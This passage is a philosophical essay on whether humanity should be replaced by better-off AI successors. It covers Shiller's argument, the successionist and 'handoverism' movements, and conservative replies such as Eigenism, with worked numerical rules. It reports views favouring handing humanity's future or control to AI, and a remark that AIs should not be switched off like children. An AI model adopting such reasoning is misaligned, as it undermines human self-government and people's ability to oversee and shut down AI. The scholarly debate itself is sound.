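Frick understands humanity as held together by traditions and family ties, which makes it more like a community than a biological species. But humanity has no council or other established way of making decisions, so Takahashi's argument doesn't clearly apply to it. Object-affecting conservatism therefore has a better case for preserving organised communities than for preserving humanity. Even that case may not require human beings to continue existing, since a village can survive a complete change of residents. If successors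 learned its dialect and crewed its lifeboat, the village might outlast its last human resident without losing anything that was good for it.

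## Arguments for AI successors and the conservative replies, 2017 to 2026

Few people dispute that it would be wrong to keep heating the climate for our own profit if people in the future will lose far more than we gain. Shiller builds the case for replacing humanity on this judgment and calls the general rule behind it the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. The principle applies even when our choice changes who will be born, as in Adams's example of energy policy.

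Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this rule should also accept its positive counterpart, the Future Beneficence Principle, which is the first step of the argument for replacement:

1. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we should, even if different beings will exist as a result.
2. People will be able to design artificial beings whose lives are significantly better than human lives and who use resources more efficiently.
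3. Resources are finite, so whatever sustains human beings can't also sustain these artificial beings.
4. Humanity could die out in comfort, without force or suicide, so the cost to us would be small.
5. So we should let humanity end and give its resources to the artificial beings.

### Harming the future and benefiting it

Many people think it is worse to harm someone than to withhold a benefit, so they might accept the first principle and reject the second. Shiller replies that this distinction is hard to apply to the distant future. Suppose one policy leads to people in 2300 with a well-being of 60, and another leads to different people with 80. If we choose the first policy, we don't lower anyone's well-being, because the better-off people never exist. A rule against lowering future well-being can then only mean that we shouldn't choose the lower level over the higher one, which the beneficence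 principle also requires.

Shiller adds that nearly every large policy harms some future people and benefits others. If only the harms counted, we could hardly adopt any policy.

The argument extends a principle proposed by the philosopher Julian Savulescu, that parents should select the child likely to have the best life. Shiller uses a broader principle because the advantages of replacement would continue for every later generation. But Shiller leaves open whether humanity would do anything wrong by continuing, and allows that a right to reproductive freedom may let individuals have human children.

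One of Shiller's stronger replies is to the objection that human imperfections make life richer. Shiller answers that evolution is very unlikely to have given us the ideal amount of misery. We don't teach children to mismanage money so that they will enjoy being solvent later. The point about evolution resembles Bostrom and Ord's doubt that human intelligence happens to be at its best level, and it is persuasive for the same reason.

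Another objection is that people could improve human beings instead of building successors. Shiller thinks starting afresh will probably be easier than repairing bodies that were not designed for it, and points out that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. The case for replacement depends heavily on this prediction about engineering. If enhancement could raise the value of continued human life from 100 to 115, the gain from replacement in the standard case would fall from 20 units to 5.

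Part of Shiller's answer to the objection from diversity is that an efficient artificial population could return much of the Earth to nature, which humans have damaged. But in a footnote Shiller finds it about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life to make room for artificial creatures, since wild animals suffer so much. Someone who accepted that view could hardly cite the recovery of nature as an advantage of replacement.

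### The premise a conservative must deny

Shiller identifies three ways to resist the conclusion. A sceptic could deny that we can create artificial minds or know that we have done so, say that we owe future generations little, or maintain that our value "cannot easily be replaced". The third is the conservative reply. Shiller finds it hard to see what is valuable about humans that successors would lack, and he dismisses naturalness as ad hoc.

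But a conservative can object to replacement even if successors have every valuable feature that humans have, because their designers can't reproduce the bearer of that value, which here is humanity itself or its communities.

So the conservative should deny step 4. Shiller measures the loss from replacement by how the last humans would fare. If humanity is worth preserving in its own right, its ending is a further loss, even if everyone alive is content. The conservative can still accept step 1 as a rule for climate policy, because a policy that changes which humans are born doesn't end humanity.

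Shiller expects resistance from "creatures attached to their own existence" and compares this attachment to biases in favour of one's own race or sex. Shiller ends the paper by saying we need only have the grace to step out of the way. Adams had used "grace" for nearly the opposite disposition, loving the beings one has without worrying that others might be more excellent.

### From a journal article to a public movement

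Shiller was writing for readers of a bioethics journal. By 2026 a similar position, known as successionism, had a following in the technology industry. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, May 2026) describes a symposium in New York in September 2025 about creating a "worthy successor" to humanity. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the symposium, called him brave for coming.

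People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and Samuel concludes that the view is becoming highly influential. Attendance is weak evidence of this, since Carson attended too. Samuel also points to prominent investors who support effective accelerationism, a movement for building advanced AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But some of those investors may want faster technology without having a view on whether humanity should continue.

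According to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Faggella defines a worthy successor as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently)" moral value. The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from capability. Shiller's argument doesn't support this, because Shiller values successors for how well their lives go, and a machine could outperform everyone on Earth without having any experiences.

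At the symposium, Faggella put consciousness at the centre. He described it as a flame and humanity as the torch that carries it, and asked whether we should pass the flame on if AI could carry it further. The image fits the view Cohen opposed almost perfectly. Describing humanity as a torch assumes that it is only a vessel for what matters, since it makes no difference which torch carries a flame.

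### Wanting replacement and accepting it

David A. Price wrote a Wall Street Journal essay about people in the technology industry whom he called "cheerful apocalyptics". According to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, some of them would be fairly content for machines to subjugate, replace or kill us. Someone who wants replacement needs a reason in its favour, such as the 20 extra units in the standard case, but someone who is merely content with it needs only to believe that nothing important counts against it. Conservatives reject that belief.

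Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes from the essay's interview with Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science. He compared AIs to children, whom parents wouldn't want to be able to switch off. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". People, including conservatives, can agree that nothing about human biology is sacred and still object to mass killing, which Shiller excludes as a route to replacement.

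Other people accept replacement on a condition. Faggella's interview with the British astrophysicist Martin Rees on the podcast The Trajectory is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he was "okay with it" if humans didn't survive, because AIs learned from human writing and so, in some sense, the human spirit would live on. This is nearly a conservative thought, since he is consoled by something lasting, but preserving what humans created doesn't preserve humans themselves.

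Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, says many people took Musk to mean that digital beings should replace us, though Musk didn't say in the post whether humans should survive afterwards.

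Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides a second group in the industry. Successionists want to build new beings from scratch, while this second group hopes that people will turn themselves into something posthuman, for example by uploading their minds. Torres thinks biological humans would disappear either way. The distinction still matters for the conservative reply, because gradual alteration may preserve existing people and relationships, which replacement by newly built beings would not.

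By the end of 2026, much of the public argument was about control. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of our species. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had just denied that he or the company supports this. Williams thinks readers could reasonably infer such support from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

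Some people expect humanity to lose control to AI but don't want it to. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI lab who considers humanity's permanent disempowerment unavoidable once superintelligence arrives, although it is "not my preferred outcome". The employee accepts that there may be a reason to preserve human self-government but denies that anyone can still act on it. Handover also differs from replacement, because humanity could survive a loss of control. Conservatives may still object to handover if they think self-government is one of the valuable things that now exist.

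### A preference for one's own kind

Nina Panickssery gives the simplest reply to the successionists, which is that we prefer our own kind. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She opposes succession because of a preference she believes biology has given her. She prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and she wouldn't have her relatives killed or sterilised to make room for people who were smarter, kinder and happier. She thinks successionists are wrong to deny this preference altogether.

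People also have an innate urge to hurt those who oppose them, and most of us try to overcome it. So the fact that a preference is innate doesn't show that we should act on it. Panickssery could answer that the urge to hurt people frustrates our other aims, while love of our own kind usually doesn't. But in the standard case it does, because keeping the planet for humans means less happiness and perhaps a smaller variety of minds. She would have to say that she still holds the preference after considering what would be lost. Many people would probably say the same about favoring their families. They could add that our concern for happiness also has a biological history, and few people think that discredits it.

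Another difficulty is that people can love those who aren't related to them. If successors were more lovable than humans, people who got to know them might come to prefer them. Their preferences would then give no reason to keep humanity, even though humanity would be no less valuable than before.

Panickssery also accepts gradual improvement if each generation endorses the next, as when humans evolved from apes. She contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. She might even accept a very fast computer simulation of human evolution if every generation in it lived a full life, so descent seems to matter more to her than having a biological body.

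But endorsement is an unreliable test. Many adults are glad of changes they would have fought at twenty, so requiring the earlier self's approval would rule out some of the best changes in a life. Accepting the later self's approval as enough would allow almost any change, since contented successors would approve of the history that produced them.

Unlike Cohen's particular value, Panickssery's preference gives a reason only to those who share it, and she doesn't expect other people to prefer her family to their own. Her preference also extends to descendants who don't exist yet, whereas Cohen's bias favours what already exists. Her reply may still matter in politics, because most people probably want humanity to continue and governments have reason to listen to them. Samuel's own answer to the successionists is similar, that value is always value to someone and "we're valuable to us".

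### Eigenism and the existing social fabric

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, tries to turn concern for one's own into a complete ethical theory. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks treats identity as a pattern of information, including memories, values and relationships, that several beings can carry to different degrees. An agent should judge an outcome by multiplying each being's wellbeing, *w*, by its connectedness to the agent's own pattern, *c*, and adding up the results:

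S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

The formula is equivalent to the total view if everyone's connectedness is 1, and to egoism if connectedness is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else. Hendrycks wants a position between the two, and applies the formula to communities as well as individuals.

Hendrycks gives the example of a mayor of Chicago who could sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a digital being that feels pleasure thousands of times more intense than ours. Selling the parks might produce more total wellbeing, but Hendrycks thinks it would betray a community whose shared history and trust the mayor has a duty to protect. A successionist could agree that the mayor shouldn't sell the parks, because the mayor's job is to serve Chicago, but deny that anyone has a similar job on behalf of humanity.

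The theory also divides credit for shared information among the beings that carry it. If ten people share a memory, each gets a tenth of the credit. Hendrycks uses this rule to show that a vast population of barely happy AIs would not be an improvement.

Suppose a community has 1,000 members, each with a wellbeing of 10. One fifth of its pattern is generic, such as its language and common knowledge, and its members alone carry the other four fifths. Their connectedness adds up to 1, so the community scores 10. Now add 9,000 strangers who share only the generic part. They are nine tenths of the people who carry that part, so their share of the total connectedness is 0.18, which leaves 0.82 for the original members. If each stranger has a wellbeing of 1, the score falls to 0.82 × 10 + 0.18 × 1 = 8.38. On the total view, adding them raises total wellbeing from 10,000 to 19,000.

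The successors in the standard case live better than we do, however, and that changes the result:

| Future | Score |
|---|---|
| The existing community, wellbeing 10 | 10 |
| The community and 9,000 strangers with wellbeing 1 | 8.38 |
| The community and 9,000 strangers with wellbeing 12 | 10.36 |
| Strangers with wellbeing 12 replace the community | 2.4 |
| Successors with wellbeing 12 who carry nine tenths of its pattern replace it | 10.8 |

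So with the penalty for redundancy, the theory opposes adding miserable or barely happy newcomers but favors adding better-off ones. Replacing the community with strangers would not count as a gain, because four fifths of its pattern would disappear with its members. The number of strangers makes no difference, which is a large departure from the total view. But replacing the community with successors who had learned nearly everything it knew and loved would count as a gain. Hendrycks wants communities to protect living people as the fullest carriers of their own patterns, but the formula itself doesn't protect them in the case shown in the last row of the table.

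Cohen would have disliked much of this. Hendrycks holds that all intrinsic value is based on wellbeing, so a statue matters only for what it does for someone. Under the theory, people should also maximise a total, although ties to the community affect how much each life adds to it. Like Panickssery's preference, the theory gives people no direct reason to preserve a community they have no connection to.

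Connectedness also has an unattractive implication. A recluse with no friends and ordinary opinions carries little of the community's pattern, so his suffering counts for little. Hendrycks recommends drawing lonely people back into networks of trust, which would help the recluse, but most of us think his suffering matters just as much before he joins.

### Adding successors without removing humans

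Conservatism gives a reason not to destroy existing things, but no general reason not to add new ones, so it may allow successors to live alongside us. If they lived far enough away, they might hardly compete with us.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, published in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, that people should eventually let wise, well-tested AIs make most important decisions. To address the worry that such AIs might reach moral conclusions that people find alien, the essay proposes a compromise in which human values govern the solar system, and perhaps some nearby space, while the AIs use more distant resources to produce as much value as possible.

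The division seems to require little sacrifice from either side. In the standard case, letting humans keep a fraction *f* of all resources loses 20*f* units, so letting them keep a millionth would lose only 0.00002. Someone who accepts the total view would therefore lose almost nothing by agreeing to coexistence. Humans would give up regions that few people have plans for and that would take a very long time to reach, so a conservative could keep nearly everything people now care about.

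Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the bargain might fail. People with common-sense moral views care little about distant galaxies only as long as nothing too ghastly happens there. Most people might be horrified if the best use of space turned out to be a huge population with lives barely worth living. Someone who objects to factory farms would also object to them in another galaxy, so dividing territory can't settle a disagreement about what anyone, anywhere, may do to conscious beings.

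Nebel thought we have reason to preserve a wilderness that no human has ever entered. If he is right, turning untouched planets into computers would destroy existing things of value, even in distant space. A conservative who agrees with him has a reason to leave those planets alone, though it may be weak compared with the good of billions of happy lives.

A more practical concern is whether coexistence would last. Torres calls it totally implausible that a ruling posthuman species would keep us once we were useless and consumed resources it wanted. That inference is hasty, because people preserve many things that are useless to them. But successors who accepted the total view would have a reason to end coexistence, since taking the last human territory would still gain 20*f*. Bentham's Bulldog also expects AIs to become so superior that humans are unlikely to stay involved in major decisions.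 The human share would then depend on the successors keeping their promises or being conservatives themselves.

Successors can destroy a community by joining it, even if they harm nobody. If 40,000 strangers moved into the fishing village of 400 people, its dialect and customs might vanish within a generation, even though no one had closed anything. Hendrycks makes a similar point about AIs and wants them to enter society only as fast as it can assimilate them. Conservatives who care about communities therefore have reason to ask both whether successors would leave humans alone and how quickly they would arrive.

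### Protection for whoever is already there

Suppose a company secretly builds a million conscious successors with friends and plans of their own. Conservatism gave no reason to create them, but once they exist and are valuable, it protects them as it protects humanity. Conservatism therefore seems to favour whoever already exists and to reward anyone who creates new beings before others can object.

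We should want much of this. A child whose parents conceived it by deceiving each other has the same claim to protection as any other child, and the blame belongs to the parents. Conservatives can likewise condemn the company without holding anything against the successors. They can also argue that if successors will have irrevocable claims to land and energy as soon as they exist, people who want to keep humanity's share should object before anyone builds the successors.

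Conservatism would give the first successors the same protection if someone designed still better ones. On Shiller's principle, the first successors should then step aside if the gain were large and they would lose little. A conservative would say that they had some reason to stay. Conservatism therefore does not favour human beings in particular, which helps to answer the charge of speciesism, but it also gives human beings no permanent priority.

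Hendrycks adds a reason successors might adopt such a principle themselves. "Today's frontier AI is tomorrow's legacy model", he writes, so a mind that discards weaker partners endorses a rule that would let stronger minds discard it later. Its peers would also have reason to distrust it. Hendrycks admits that reputation rarely deters anyone completely. A successor that expected to remain the strongest, or to need no partners, would have little reason to fear the precedent.

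Copying makes the protection harder to apply. Suppose an AI makes a thousand identical copies of itself for an afternoon's work and then deletes all but one. Hendrycks compares this to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, which would leave the play intact. He thinks deletion becomes more serious as the copies have different conversations and become less alike. Cohen's principle concerns particular things, so if each copy is a conscious individual with final value, the principle seems to give some reason to keep all thousand. It was meant for things like colleges and statues, and it could become extremely demanding once anyone can make a thousand valuable things in a second.

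Eigenism avoids this, because new beings gain weight in a community's decisions only as they form ties with it. Hendrycks would also limit AIs' autonomy until they have formed those ties. The company would therefore gain little by building a million AIs overnight. But those AIs would count least on their first day, when they were most vulnerable. An abandoned newborn also has hardly any ties to the community, yet few people think its life is less worth protecting for that reason.

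## How much better the successors would have to be

Cohen and Frick both argue that there is a reason to keep certain valuable things, but neither says how strong it is. If people gave too little weight to keeping humanity and allowed it to be replaced, the mistake would be hard to reverse.

In the standard case, humanity's future is worth 100 units and the successors' is worth 120, so any reason to keep humanity is sufficient if it is worth more than 20 units. But the gain from replacing humanity could be far larger. Mogensen notes that some people think preventing extinction is especially important because the future has room for so many flourishing lives. The future has the same room for successors, and Shiller expects them to use resources more efficiently.

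Suppose each unit represents 100 million good lives. Continued human life then contains 10 billion such lives, and a successor future worth a million units contains 100 trillion. The reason to preserve humanity doesn't grow with the number of successors, because there is only one humanity to preserve. So if the successors' value grows in proportion to their number, enough of them will outweigh that reason, whatever finite weight we give it.

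### A cost paid once or a cost that lasts

In *Against Conservatism About Value*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that conservatives face problems however they measure the badness of replacement. On "one-shot conservatism", replacing something is bad only at the moment it happens. Suppose this badness amounts to 1,000 units of value. If a different child would be 1,500 units happier than yours, replacing your child is a net gain of 500 units, so you should do it, even though conservatism was supposed to explain why you shouldn't.

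According to "long-term conservatism", the loss continues for as long as the original would have lasted. Bentham's Bulldog compares a world where someone lives for ever with one where that person dies after 100 years and a slightly happier person takes their place. A century later, someone happier still replaces the second person, and so on. The long-term conservative thinks each replacement makes things worse. But after enough replacements, people are so well off that their world looks like utopia, and the conservative has to rank it below the world with one barely happy immortal.

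Some numbers, which are not in the essay, make the problem clearer. Suppose the first person enjoys 10 units of welfare per century and each replacement enjoys 1 unit more than the last. Suppose also that every replacement has a lasting cost of 2 units per century. After *n* replacements, the score for a century is:

10 + n − 2n = 10 − n

After 90 replacements, the person alive enjoys 100 units a century, ten times as much as the first person did, but the century's score is −80.

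A conservative could object that this counts too many losses. If the first person had lived on, none of the others would have existed, so at any time only one person who would otherwise be there is missing. If we count only that loss, the score after 90 replacements is 98, much better than 10. The conservative would still refuse each replacement when it was offered, because each one gains 1 unit and loses 2, but might accept the whole series in advance.

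That sounds inconsistent, and Bentham's Bulldog assumes that "better than" gives a single ranking of all possible worlds. But conservatives can say, as Nebel did in his reply to the charge of bias, that what they should prefer depends on what already exists. At the start, only the first person exists, so conservatives have nobody else to be loyal to.

Counting the loss only once also has a problem, because its importance then depends on how long the successors last. An improvement of 1 unit per century makes up for a loss of 1,000 units after 1,000 centuries. Counting a one-time loss would therefore rule out replacing humanity with slightly better successors only if they weren't going to last very long.

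### Moderates and whole lives

One reply printed beneath the essay is that conservatives should be moderates rather than absolutists. It compares them to deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they would produce more good. A moderate deontologist may refuse to kill one innocent person to save two, but agree to do it to save a million. Similarly, a moderate conservative can accept a much better replacement but reject one that is only slightly better. Cohen's view was moderate in this way.

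Moderation is easy to accept for statues and colleges. If closing All Souls would somehow lead to a cure for cancer, few people would insist on keeping it open. It is harder to accept for children, since most parents would refuse to exchange a child for a happier one, however large the gain. But parents have duties to their children that nobody has to a college, and a child has a claim not to be discarded. Our certainty about the child may come from these duties and claims, in which case it is weak evidence of how strong the conservative reason is. Nor would any parent lose a child if humanity were replaced because people stopped having children.

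Another reply is that we should compare whole lives instead of moments. Someone who enjoys 10 units per century for ever will eventually have had a better life than someone who enjoys 10,000 units in a single century and then dies. The immortal catches up after 1,000 centuries. So a world where people live for ever might be more of a utopia than one where happier people keep dying.

This is a fair criticism of the example, but it adds very little to the case for keeping humanity. Human beings aren't immortal, and replacing them by having no more children doesn't shorten anyone's life. If we treat humanity as the long-lived individual, the successors' civilisation could last just as long in the standard case. The total view also adds up the welfare of everyone in the chain, so a long series of very happy people contains more value than one moderately happy immortal, even if none of them has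 a better life than the immortal.

The same commenter suggests that the penalty for replacing a person might be a fixed amount, a proportion of the value that person would otherwise have produced, or a combination of the two.

### Three rules for the standard case

Both kinds of penalty can be tried on humanity, along with a rule that doesn't use a penalty at all. The three rules here are illustrations with invented numbers, not published theories:

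- Fixed cost: subtract 50 units from the value of the successors' future, and replace humanity only if more than 100 units remain.
- Doubling: replace humanity only if the successors' future is worth at least twice as much as humanity's.
- Permission: people may refuse to replace humanity, whatever the gain.

| Value of the successors' future | Fixed cost of 50 | Doubling | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
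| 120 | Keep humanity, since 70 is less than 100 | Keep humanity | May keep humanity |
| 220 | Replace, since 170 is more than 100 | Replace | May keep humanity |
| 1,000,000 | Replace, since 999,950 is more than 100 | Replace | May keep humanity |

The fixed cost and the doubling rule both forbid replacing humanity for a gain of 20 units, but both permit it for a large enough gain. Choosing bigger numbers only raises the threshold. A fixed cost of 5,000 would permit replacement once the successors' future was worth more than 5,100, and a rule requiring a tenfold improvement would permit it at 1,000.

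The fixed cost also gives very valuable things surprisingly little protection. If something is worth 1 unit, its replacement has to be worth more than 51. But if a civilisation is worth 10,000 units, a replacement worth 10,051 is good enough, though it is only about 0.5% better. Under both the doubling rule and the multiplier that Quigley suggests for familiar things, the required gain grows with the value of what we would lose. With a multiplier of 1.2, humanity would count as 120 units and exactly tie with the successors in the standard case.

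The doubling rule gives odd results when improvements come in stages. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 units, and engineers can build successors whose future would be worth 190. Under the rule, people should refuse to be replaced, because 190 is less than 200. If those successors existed anyway, and someone offered to replace them with others worth 361 units, 1.9 times as much again, the successors should refuse too, because 361 is less than 380. But if the engineers offered to replace humanity directly with the successors worth 361, people should accept, because 361 is more than 200.

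A conservative can partly explain this by pointing out that going from 100 to 361 in two stages destroys both humanity and the intermediate successors, whereas going there directly destroys only humanity. Similarly, if each replacement carries a fixed loss of 50, people should refuse to go from 100 to 140 or from 140 to 180, but accept going straight from 100 to 180, because the loss is then incurred only once.

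Even with this explanation, someone who wanted to replace humanity would do well to hold back modestly better successors until much better ones were ready. This is awkward, because most people would probably find a sudden leap more alarming than a series of modest steps. Neither rule would apply, though, if the steps changed human beings but left humanity in existence, because that wouldn't be replacement.

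Sass reports a more general complaint from consequentialists, who want a principled test for when conservatives should accept a replacement. Conservatives could answer that some things are significant enough to keep, but consequentialists already weigh significance against other benefits, and calling it a brute fact that we ought to keep something doesn't explain why. The complaint applies to the doubling rule because nothing in Cohen's argument supports a factor of two over a factor of three.

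### How much of the world a fixed cost would protect

People could also leave humanity some of the resources and give the successors the rest. Suppose that value is proportional to resources and that even a small human population would count as keeping humanity. If the future would be worth 100 with humans using all the resources and 220 with the successors using them, leaving humans a fraction *f* lowers the total by 120*f* compared with giving the successors everything. A 50-unit reason to keep humanity would justify that loss as long as *f* is no more than five twelfths, or about 42 per cent.

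If the successors' future would be worth a million units, leaving humans a fraction *f* of the resources lowers the total by 999,900*f*. The same reason then justifies leaving humans only about one part in 20,000. That share of the Earth's land would be roughly 7,500 square kilometres, a little less than the area of Crete. If the resources included thousands of other planetary systems, the same share might be more than the whole Earth.

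So an enormous gain doesn't have to mean the end of humanity, even for someone who gives the conservative reason only a modest fixed weight. But the share that this reason justifies leaving to humans shrinks as the successors get better at using resources. At a billion units, humans would keep one part in 20 million, or about 7 square kilometres of the Earth's land, which hardly any existing communities would survive on.

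### The price of a permission to refuse

A permission to refuse replacement however large the gain avoids this problem. But if each unit represents a hundred million good lives, it would let people turn down 100 trillion good lives in order to have ten billion human ones. Someone who thinks the number of good lives matters greatly will find that very hard to accept.

Adams points out that beings who are never created lose nothing, which makes it easier to justify keeping humanity rather than replacing it with better successors. Refusing to replace humanity would then mean giving up impersonal value, and it is more reasonable to give up impersonal value for something you love than to let existing people suffer for the same thing.

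The permission is much less plausible when the gain would go to beings who will exist anyway. Suppose most of the million units came from ending the suffering of farm animals, and only the successors would ever end it. A preference for human company would hardly justify letting that suffering continue. A sensible version of the permission would therefore cover only gains from creating happy new beings, so it would no longer be unconditional.

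Another drawback for conservatives is that if people may either keep humanity or replace it, those who replace it do nothing wrong, even if the gain is only 20 units. Conservatives could combine the permission with the doubling rule, so that people should keep humanity if the successors' future is worth less than 200 units and may choose either if it is worth more. The exact threshold would then matter less, because a rise from 199 to 201 would only make replacement permissible, whereas under the doubling rule alone it would make replacement obligatory.

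An even stronger rule would forbid replacement no matter how large the gain. Sass thinks "even the most extreme reactionary" would struggle to defend such a rule for every valuable thing that exists. The rule might seem easier to defend if it protected only humanity, but its supporters would have to explain why humanity deserves absolute protection when cathedrals and colleges don't.

### Whether a million happy lives give a reason to create them

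The objection from enormous gains assumes that the reason to create successors grows in proportion to the value their lives would contain. Many people think reasons to create happy beings are weaker than reasons to benefit those who exist, but this difference alone doesn't answer the objection.

Suppose value in lives not yet begun counts for a thousandth as much as other value and, for simplicity, that all 100 units of continued human life belong to people not yet born. Those units then count as 0.1, and a successors' future worth 220 counts as 0.22. If the separate reason to preserve humanity is worth 50 and is not discounted, the case for keeping humanity comes to 50.1. The successors' future would have to be worth more than 50,100 units to outweigh it, compared with 150 without the discount. A future worth a million units would count as 1,000 and would still far outweigh the case for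 keeping humanity.

The objection fails completely only if the value of new happy lives gives us no reason to create them, or if the strength of that reason has an upper limit. Nebel's object-affecting conservatism allows us to say that the successors' own good gives us no reason to create them. But the same would then be true of future human beings, so we would need another reason to want humanity to continue, such as its final value.

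An upper limit is harder to defend. If the reason to create happy lives stopped growing after the first trillion, we would have no additional reason to want the successors to create another trillion equally good lives, even if doing so made no one worse off. Some people may accept that, but it is hard to see why the limit should be a trillion, or why it should be low enough to protect humanity.

### Can one scale measure both reasons?

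The fixed cost and the doubling rule treat the reason to keep humanity as measurable in the same units as total value. That is less clearly right if the reason comes from partiality or from what is good for humanity itself.

People seem to weigh partiality against other people's welfare. You might miss a friend's wedding to drive an injured stranger to hospital, but you wouldn't miss it to save a stranger the price of a taxi. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* allows partiality towards humanity only "up to a point". If there is such a point, a large enough difference in value would outweigh partiality.

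Two goods can also be distinct and still be weighed against each other. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, by Chappell, holds that this is true of my happiness and yours, and a conservative could similarly treat humanity as a separate good with its own weight. But my happiness and yours are goods of the same kind, so ten units of one obviously weigh as much as ten units of the other. There is no equally obvious way to determine how many happy lives weigh as much as the survival of humanity.

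Those who deny that there is a common scale can point out that a mother who saves her own child instead of two strangers needn't think the outcome is better. Adding 2 units to the outcome's value to represent her love would misdescribe her reason, which is a reason for her to save her child, not for everyone to prefer that outcome. Unlike hers, the reason in object-affecting conservatism is one that anyone can have, but as Quigley explains, it too is independent of reasons to promote value.

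If there is no common scale, some comparisons may have no exact answer. Fanciullo considers this possibility using the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea of "imprecise equality". Suppose neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius. If they had been exactly equal, one more good paper would have made Einstein the greater. But it seems an extra paper wouldn't have done that, so they were only imprecisely equal.

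A human future worth 100 and a successors' future worth 220 might be imprecisely equal once we take the reason to preserve humanity into account. Raising the value of the successors' future to 221 would improve it, but not necessarily enough to make it better than keeping humanity. This would explain why many people can't say what the right exchange rate is, and why a slightly larger gain doesn't change their minds.

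Even if no common scale exists for comparing humanity's future with its successors', a large enough gain could still favor replacement. Bach was clearly a greater genius than a mediocre scientist, even though music and science are different. A successors' future worth a million units might likewise be clearly preferable to humanity's, even if one worth 220 isn't. Someone who would refuse replacement at 220 and accept it at a million has to change their answer somewhere in between, whether or not they think a common scale exists.

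Fanciullo thinks this is a serious problem. He considers futures in which some lives are worth living and others aren't, and asks where such a future stops being imprecisely equal to extinction and becomes worse. He finds any particular answer arbitrary. He admits that there may be a correct answer that we don't know, so the difficulty doesn't prove that humanity has no special value. But he thinks it should make us suspicious of the idea, especially since a theory that counts only welfare gives a straightforward answer in every case.

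The verdicts are straightforward only once someone has supplied the numbers. In the standard case, the successors' future is worth 120 by stipulation, but in real life people would have to decide how much a successor's enjoyment of mathematics is worth compared with a human friendship, or how many mild pleasures make up for an hour of pain. Supporters of the total view have no precise way to settle these questions either. They still have an advantage, because conservatives must answer the same questions and also decide how much extra weight to give humanity.
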